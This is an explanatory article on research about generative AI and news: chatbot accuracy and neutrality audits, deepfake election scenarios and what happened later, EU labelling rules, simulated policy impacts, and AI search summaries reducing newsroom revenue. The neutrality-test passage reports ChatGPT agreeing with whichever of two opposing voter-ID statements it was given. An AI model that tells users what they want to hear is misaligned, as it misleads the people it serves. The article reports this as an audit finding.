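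The judges' mistakes, at 14%, matter when a chatbot's error rate is low. If they fell evenly on good and bad answers, even a flawless chatbot would appear to make errors in 14% of its responses. ChatGPT's error rate was about 9%, so the judges' mistakes on accuracy can't be evenly spread. A single agreement figure doesn't show whether the judges tend to miss real errors or to flag correct statements. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok (43%) is probably too wide to come from the judges' mistakes alone, but the two-point gap between Claude (41%) and Grok is of little use to a newsroom.

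NewsBench supports the case for measuring journalistic values separately. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. Forum AI's headline figure instead combines the measures, counting 90% of responses about the midterm elections as flawed because they contained a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Those faults are not equally serious, and some citations may not be faults at all. It is hard to defend Claude's citing the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has, but the newspaper could be a proper source on Beijing's position.

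As part of its neutrality test, Forum AI asked the chatbots to respond to two opposing statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini passed, but Grok took the right-wing position both times, and ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given. Using only one of the prompts would have made ChatGPT's tendency to agree with the user look like a political lean.

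Forum AI calls the audit independent, and it does not make any of the four chatbots. But the results promote its own judging technology, so it has an interest in how they are received. The judges are also proprietary, so a newsroom cannot adapt them as it could a notebook. At Santa Clara University, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) took a more open approach to a narrower task. In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, they tested 13 models on identifying and labelling the sources in news stories, and they included their definitions and prompts so that other newsrooms can repeat the test on their own articles. The test is also directly relevant to attribution drift, since a tool has to identify who made a claim before it can keep that person's name attached.

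## Anticipating harm to elections and to the business of news

Diakopoulos and his co-authors use scenario writing to study harms that have not happened yet, since benchmarks can only test systems that already exist. In this method, people write short, plausible stories about the future. Deciding who acts, what they want and who gets hurt makes the writer work out how a harm would come about.

### Deepfakes and the 2020 election

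Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, applied the method to the 2020 US presidential election. They published seven scenarios in *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (Nieman Lab, 2019). Later that year they analysed eight scenarios in *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes* (Diakopoulos and Johnson, 2019).

They deliberately varied the stories. The forger might be a campaign, a political action committee or a foreign government, and might want to help a candidate, hurt a rival or disrupt the vote. The fake might be a video, an audio recording or a still image, and might spread through social media, podcasts or private messages.

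In one scenario, Donald Trump's campaign staff fake a video of Elizabeth Warren insulting white men and post it three days before the election. Warren and the news channels expose it within hours, but it still drives Trump's supporters to the polls. In another, African-American voters in three states receive emails in which a synthetic version of the civil rights leader Al Sharpton greets them by name and vouches for directions to the wrong polling place. In a third, a foreign power texts voters fake sexual images of themselves and threatens to release them if they vote. The scenario missing from the Nieman Lab set, which ViSmedia's *The Real Threat of Fake Faces* reproduces, is milder. A satirical show lets viewers make parody videos of the candidates, and about one in ten viewers doesn't realize they are parodies.

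Diakopoulos and Johnson identify harms to voters, to candidates and to the election itself. Deception makes it harder for voters to choose in their own interest, and threats may keep them at home. Candidates can lose their reputations or suffer "persona plagiarism", the authors' term for taking someone's face and voice and attributing to them things they never said or did. Even a flattering fake can be persona plagiarism, as in a story about a veterans' group that synthesises footage of its candidate rescuing soldiers in Iraq. The election suffers when people doubt the result, and they may doubt it even if the fakes changed very few votes.

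*How can Deepfakes Impact the 2020 US Elections?*, an article from the University of Bergen research project ViSmedia, proposes four remedies: media literacy, "subject defense" (helping the people depicted to protect themselves), verification, and moderating the publicity a fake receives. It also acknowledges their weaknesses. Teaching people to distrust video may help liars dismiss genuine recordings, an effect known as the liar's dividend. A campaign that watches for fakes can debunk them quickly, but only after people have seen them. Verification software can't tell parody from deceit, so it needs human moderators.

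Some of the advice also goes out of date. In *What To Do About Deepfakes*, published in Communications of the ACM, the pair recalled that early methods produced unconvincing eyes, so viewers could learn to check the blinking, but newer methods had already fixed that. Detection software could exceed 90% accuracy on familiar material but struggled with new material.

The scenarios show what is plausible, which the authors describe as what a reader might "reasonably believe could happen", but not how likely it is. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because every detail has to come true. Suppose the Warren story requires that the staff make the video, that platforms fail to stop it, that voters believe it or don't care, and that it brings out enough of them to affect the result. If, for illustration, each step had an even chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole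 story would have a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. But many different stories can end in the same harm, so the harm may be more likely than any one of them.

### What happened in 2020 and later

The wave of deepfakes that many people feared did not arrive in 2020. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, concluded that malicious political deepfakes played a minor role. The fakes that drew attention included a doctored clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue and a dossier on his son's business in China attributed to "Martin Aspen", an invented analyst with an AI-generated portrait.

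Meneses suggests four reasons. Platforms had adopted stricter rules, and California had banned deceptive media about candidates in the 60 days before an election. Good deepfakes were expensive and difficult to make, while selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. The public was also more alert to disinformation than in 2016. Meneses argues that the warnings caused much of this and so helped to prevent the predicted harm.

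That is possible but hard to test, because the election would also have been quiet if the threat had been exaggerated. Under the cost explanation, the warnings did not contribute to the quiet election. Meneses finished the paper within three months of the vote and acknowledges that platforms may have blocked deepfakes the public never saw.

Later cases more closely resembled the scenarios. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting the Threat of Deepfakes in Politics* describes AI-generated recordings of politicians discussing election fraud, which circulated days before a close election in Slovakia in 2023. In Iowa, a political advertisement used an AI imitation of Trump's voice to read a criticism that he had apparently written on social media but not spoken. Its sponsors spent at least $1 million on airtime. Like the fake rescue in Iraq, the advertisement used synthetic material to support a claim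 that was partly true.

These cases show that campaigns and forgers use the technology, but not that it changed an election result. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an in-depth study of Taiwan and India, notes that, with important exceptions, deceptive use of AI in the 2024 elections was more limited than researchers had expected. It also argues that the focus on deception has obscured a much wider range of political uses.

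### The argument that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had predicted that generative AI would have a modest effect. They argue mainly that misinformation has no effect unless people see it, and that people's attention is limited. The internet already holds more free misinformation than most people want. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, often because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. Someone who uses AI to write a thousand more false articles therefore mostly competes for the same readers.

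They doubt that better fakes would change this. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and AI can improve reliable news too. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, they estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. The main obstacle to personalised messages is the cost of reaching people, not of writing the messages. They also play down the liar's dividend, since politicians were dismissing real recordings as fake before generative AI, and whether people believe these denials depends largely on partisanship.

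After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that AI had mattered much less than familiar influences such as politicians' willingness to lie. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. If campaigns that spend billions of dollars rarely change minds, a forger will find it difficult too. But the average effect of ordinary campaigning is weak evidence about a rare event, such as a fake scandal on the eve of a very close vote. The 2023 paper also relies mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies and acknowledges that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

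The objection is a good reason to doubt the Warren scenario, which depends on a fake reaching and influencing a mass audience. It applies less to the Sharpton emails, because voters can follow false directions without wanting misinformation or changing their political views, although the sender still has to reach them. The objection doesn't apply to persona plagiarism, because a fake can harm the person it imitates without changing any votes.

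The argument also doesn't cover the chatbot errors that Diakopoulos has measured. *Misinformation reloaded?* largely sets unintended errors aside, saying only that its authors see no clear way for them to spread and become a serious risk to society. People who ask a chatbot for the news want accurate news, so low demand for falsehood doesn't protect them from these errors. The deepfake study does not examine what chatbots tell voters either.

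### What 119 Europeans feared

Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote their own scenarios. In *Anticipating Impacts*, a study of news more broadly, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people who would be affected to write them. They recruited 156 residents of EU countries through the survey platform Prolific, divided equally among news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and technology developers. Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about a harm that generative AI might do to the news.

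To make sure people, not chatbots, had written the stories, the researchers blocked pasting and looked for four warning signs, including a high score from an AI detector and a finishing time under 20 minutes. They dropped 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed at least two of the signs, which left 119.

They sorted the harms into ten themes and fifty specific impacts. Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of news, most often through errors, sensationalism or bias. Job losses were among the most common impacts, and many stories featured fake news, political manipulation or a more polarised public. The links between these harms are more informative than the list. In many stories, for example, financial pressure leads a newsroom to publish AI text without checking it, which causes errors.

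The groups worried about different things. News consumers wrote more about mental health and whether they could still trust what they read. Content creators focused on the quality of news, and stressed copyright when asked for remedies. Developers raised security problems such as hacking, and proposed far more technical fixes than the others. Nobody mentioned AI's environmental harms, which experts often list.

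These differences support asking several groups, but they don't measure opinion. The researchers asked for negative impacts, so the stories can't show whether people expected more harm than good. The respondents were mostly white and well educated, and they did not rate how likely or serious the harms were. Kieslich and colleagues recommend such ratings as a next step.

### Would a label help?

After writing their stories, the respondents considered a rule in the draft EU AI Act that would require clear disclosure from anyone who used generative AI to create content. They explained whether the rule would have changed their story, and the researchers sorted the answers.

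| Group | Highly effective | Partly effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Content creators | 13 (34%) | 7 (18%) | 11 (29%) |
| Technology developers | 17 (44%) | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) |

The remaining respondents were unsure, expected little change or thought the rule irrelevant to their story. Content creators look the most sceptical, but the groups are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The doubters sensibly argued that readers may stop noticing labels, as smokers do with the warnings on cigarette packs, and that people who want to deceive will ignore the law.

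The rule that became law is also narrower than the one the respondents judged. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label once an editor had checked it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its transparency duties, now in Article 50, from 2 August 2026.

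Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tried to compare futures with and without the transparency rule. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write stories set in the United States in 2029, three for each of the fifty impacts. They then gave it the text of Article 50 and had it rewrite each story as if the rule were in force. After discarding impacts that the model failed to depict, they had 117 pairs of stories covering 39 impacts.

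A total of 234 people in the United States rated the stories, and six people read each pair. They scored severity, plausibility, magnitude (how many people the harm could affect) and how specific the harm was to vulnerable groups, each from 1 to 5. Average severity was 3.66 without the rule and 0.38 points lower with it. Magnitude fell by 0.23, while plausibility, at 3.94, barely changed.

The fall in severity was statistically significant for copyright (0.89 points), autonomy (0.72), labour (0.63), politics (0.56), well-being (0.44), trust in news (0.36) and the quality of news (0.34). It was not significant for education, security or social cohesion.

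These ratings are weak evidence about the law, because GPT-4 generated the law's effects in the stories. In one original story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an AI label and the public pays attention to a fact-check. This version is based on the assumption that readers notice, which the sceptics in the earlier survey doubted. The 0.78-point fall in severity for job losses is also questionable, since it is hard to see how a label would keep reporters employed. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to explore policies with few resources before testing them properly, which is a reasonable use.

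### Searching two billion combinations of policies

Governments can also combine policies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method to mixtures of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Helberger and Diakopoulos were the other authors. Members of the public had suggested the measures in earlier work, and the 31 for political manipulation alone allow 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, combinations. The researchers scored a combination as

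F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C the cost and D the public's support for the measures. The weights α, β and γ let a policymaker decide how much each one counts.

To calculate M, one OpenAI model rewrote the stories as if the measures were in force, and another, o3-mini, rated the change. A genetic algorithm searched for combinations of measures that scored highly. It began with random combinations, then repeatedly mixed the better ones and made occasional random changes until the scores stopped improving.

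When only harm reduction counted, the algorithm chose 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. When cost counted equally with harm reduction, it chose about 3 measures, and severity still fell by 1.67. When harm reduction, cost and public support all counted equally, it usually chose one measure, and severity fell by 1.28. If the model is right, a few inexpensive measures achieve most of the benefit. But the model may tend to write a happy ending for any sensible policy, which would produce the same pattern.

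The ratings have weaknesses too. In a test on 18 stories, the model's severity scores tracked average human ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.79). But the people who rated each story in the 2024 study's dataset had barely agreed with one another (a reliability of 0.07). The four authors also served as the expert panel on costs. They ruled out some popular ideas, including a requirement for social media companies to label every AI-generated post, because current technology can't identify them all. Without costs factored in, two-thirds of the algorithm's runs included at least one measure that the panel considered unworkable. Barnett and colleagues stress that they model perceived harm and that the results are only a starting point for policymakers.

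### From an AI answer to a smaller newsroom

The measures that the algorithm chose most often for unemployment included "News publishers should not replace journalists with AI." That would address the threat many of the European respondents imagined, in which publishers replace staff with software and cheap AI news undercuts everyone else. It would not help a publisher that can no longer afford its journalists. The respondents wrote about lost revenue, but none of the fifty impacts is a loss of readers to AI answers in search. They wrote their stories before Google began widely adding AI summaries to its results in 2024.

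A newspaper pays for a story before anyone reads it and earns the money back when people visit its site. Many of those visits come through search engines, and an AI summary can now replace them. The Pew Research Center measured how often 900 American adults clicked on links in search results in March 2025. When the results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

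Pew counted clicks to all kinds of websites, not just news. The comparison also can't prove that the summaries caused the whole gap, because Google shows them for some kinds of question more than others. Still, it provides a rough basis for the next step. Suppose a local paper earns 30% of its income from readers who come through search, and those visits fall in the same proportion, from 15 to 8, or by 47%. The paper loses

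0.30 × 0.47 ≈ 0.14

or 14% of its income. If it cuts its newsroom to match, it loses about one reporter in seven.

The 30% is an assumption, and the loss will vary widely. A paper whose readers subscribe and go straight to its site would lose less, and payments from AI companies for the use of articles could offset part of the loss. Diakopoulos thinks the effect on jobs depends on managers, but a manager can choose to spend the time AI saves on better-sourced stories only if the paper can still pay the reporters.

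Less reporting would eventually affect AI answers too, because a chatbot that searches the web can't retrieve an account of a council meeting that no reporter attended.

Simon, Altay and Mercier's objection doesn't apply to this harm, which can occur without false information. Their argument even depends partly on avoiding it, because they credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, and someone has to keep paying for that work.
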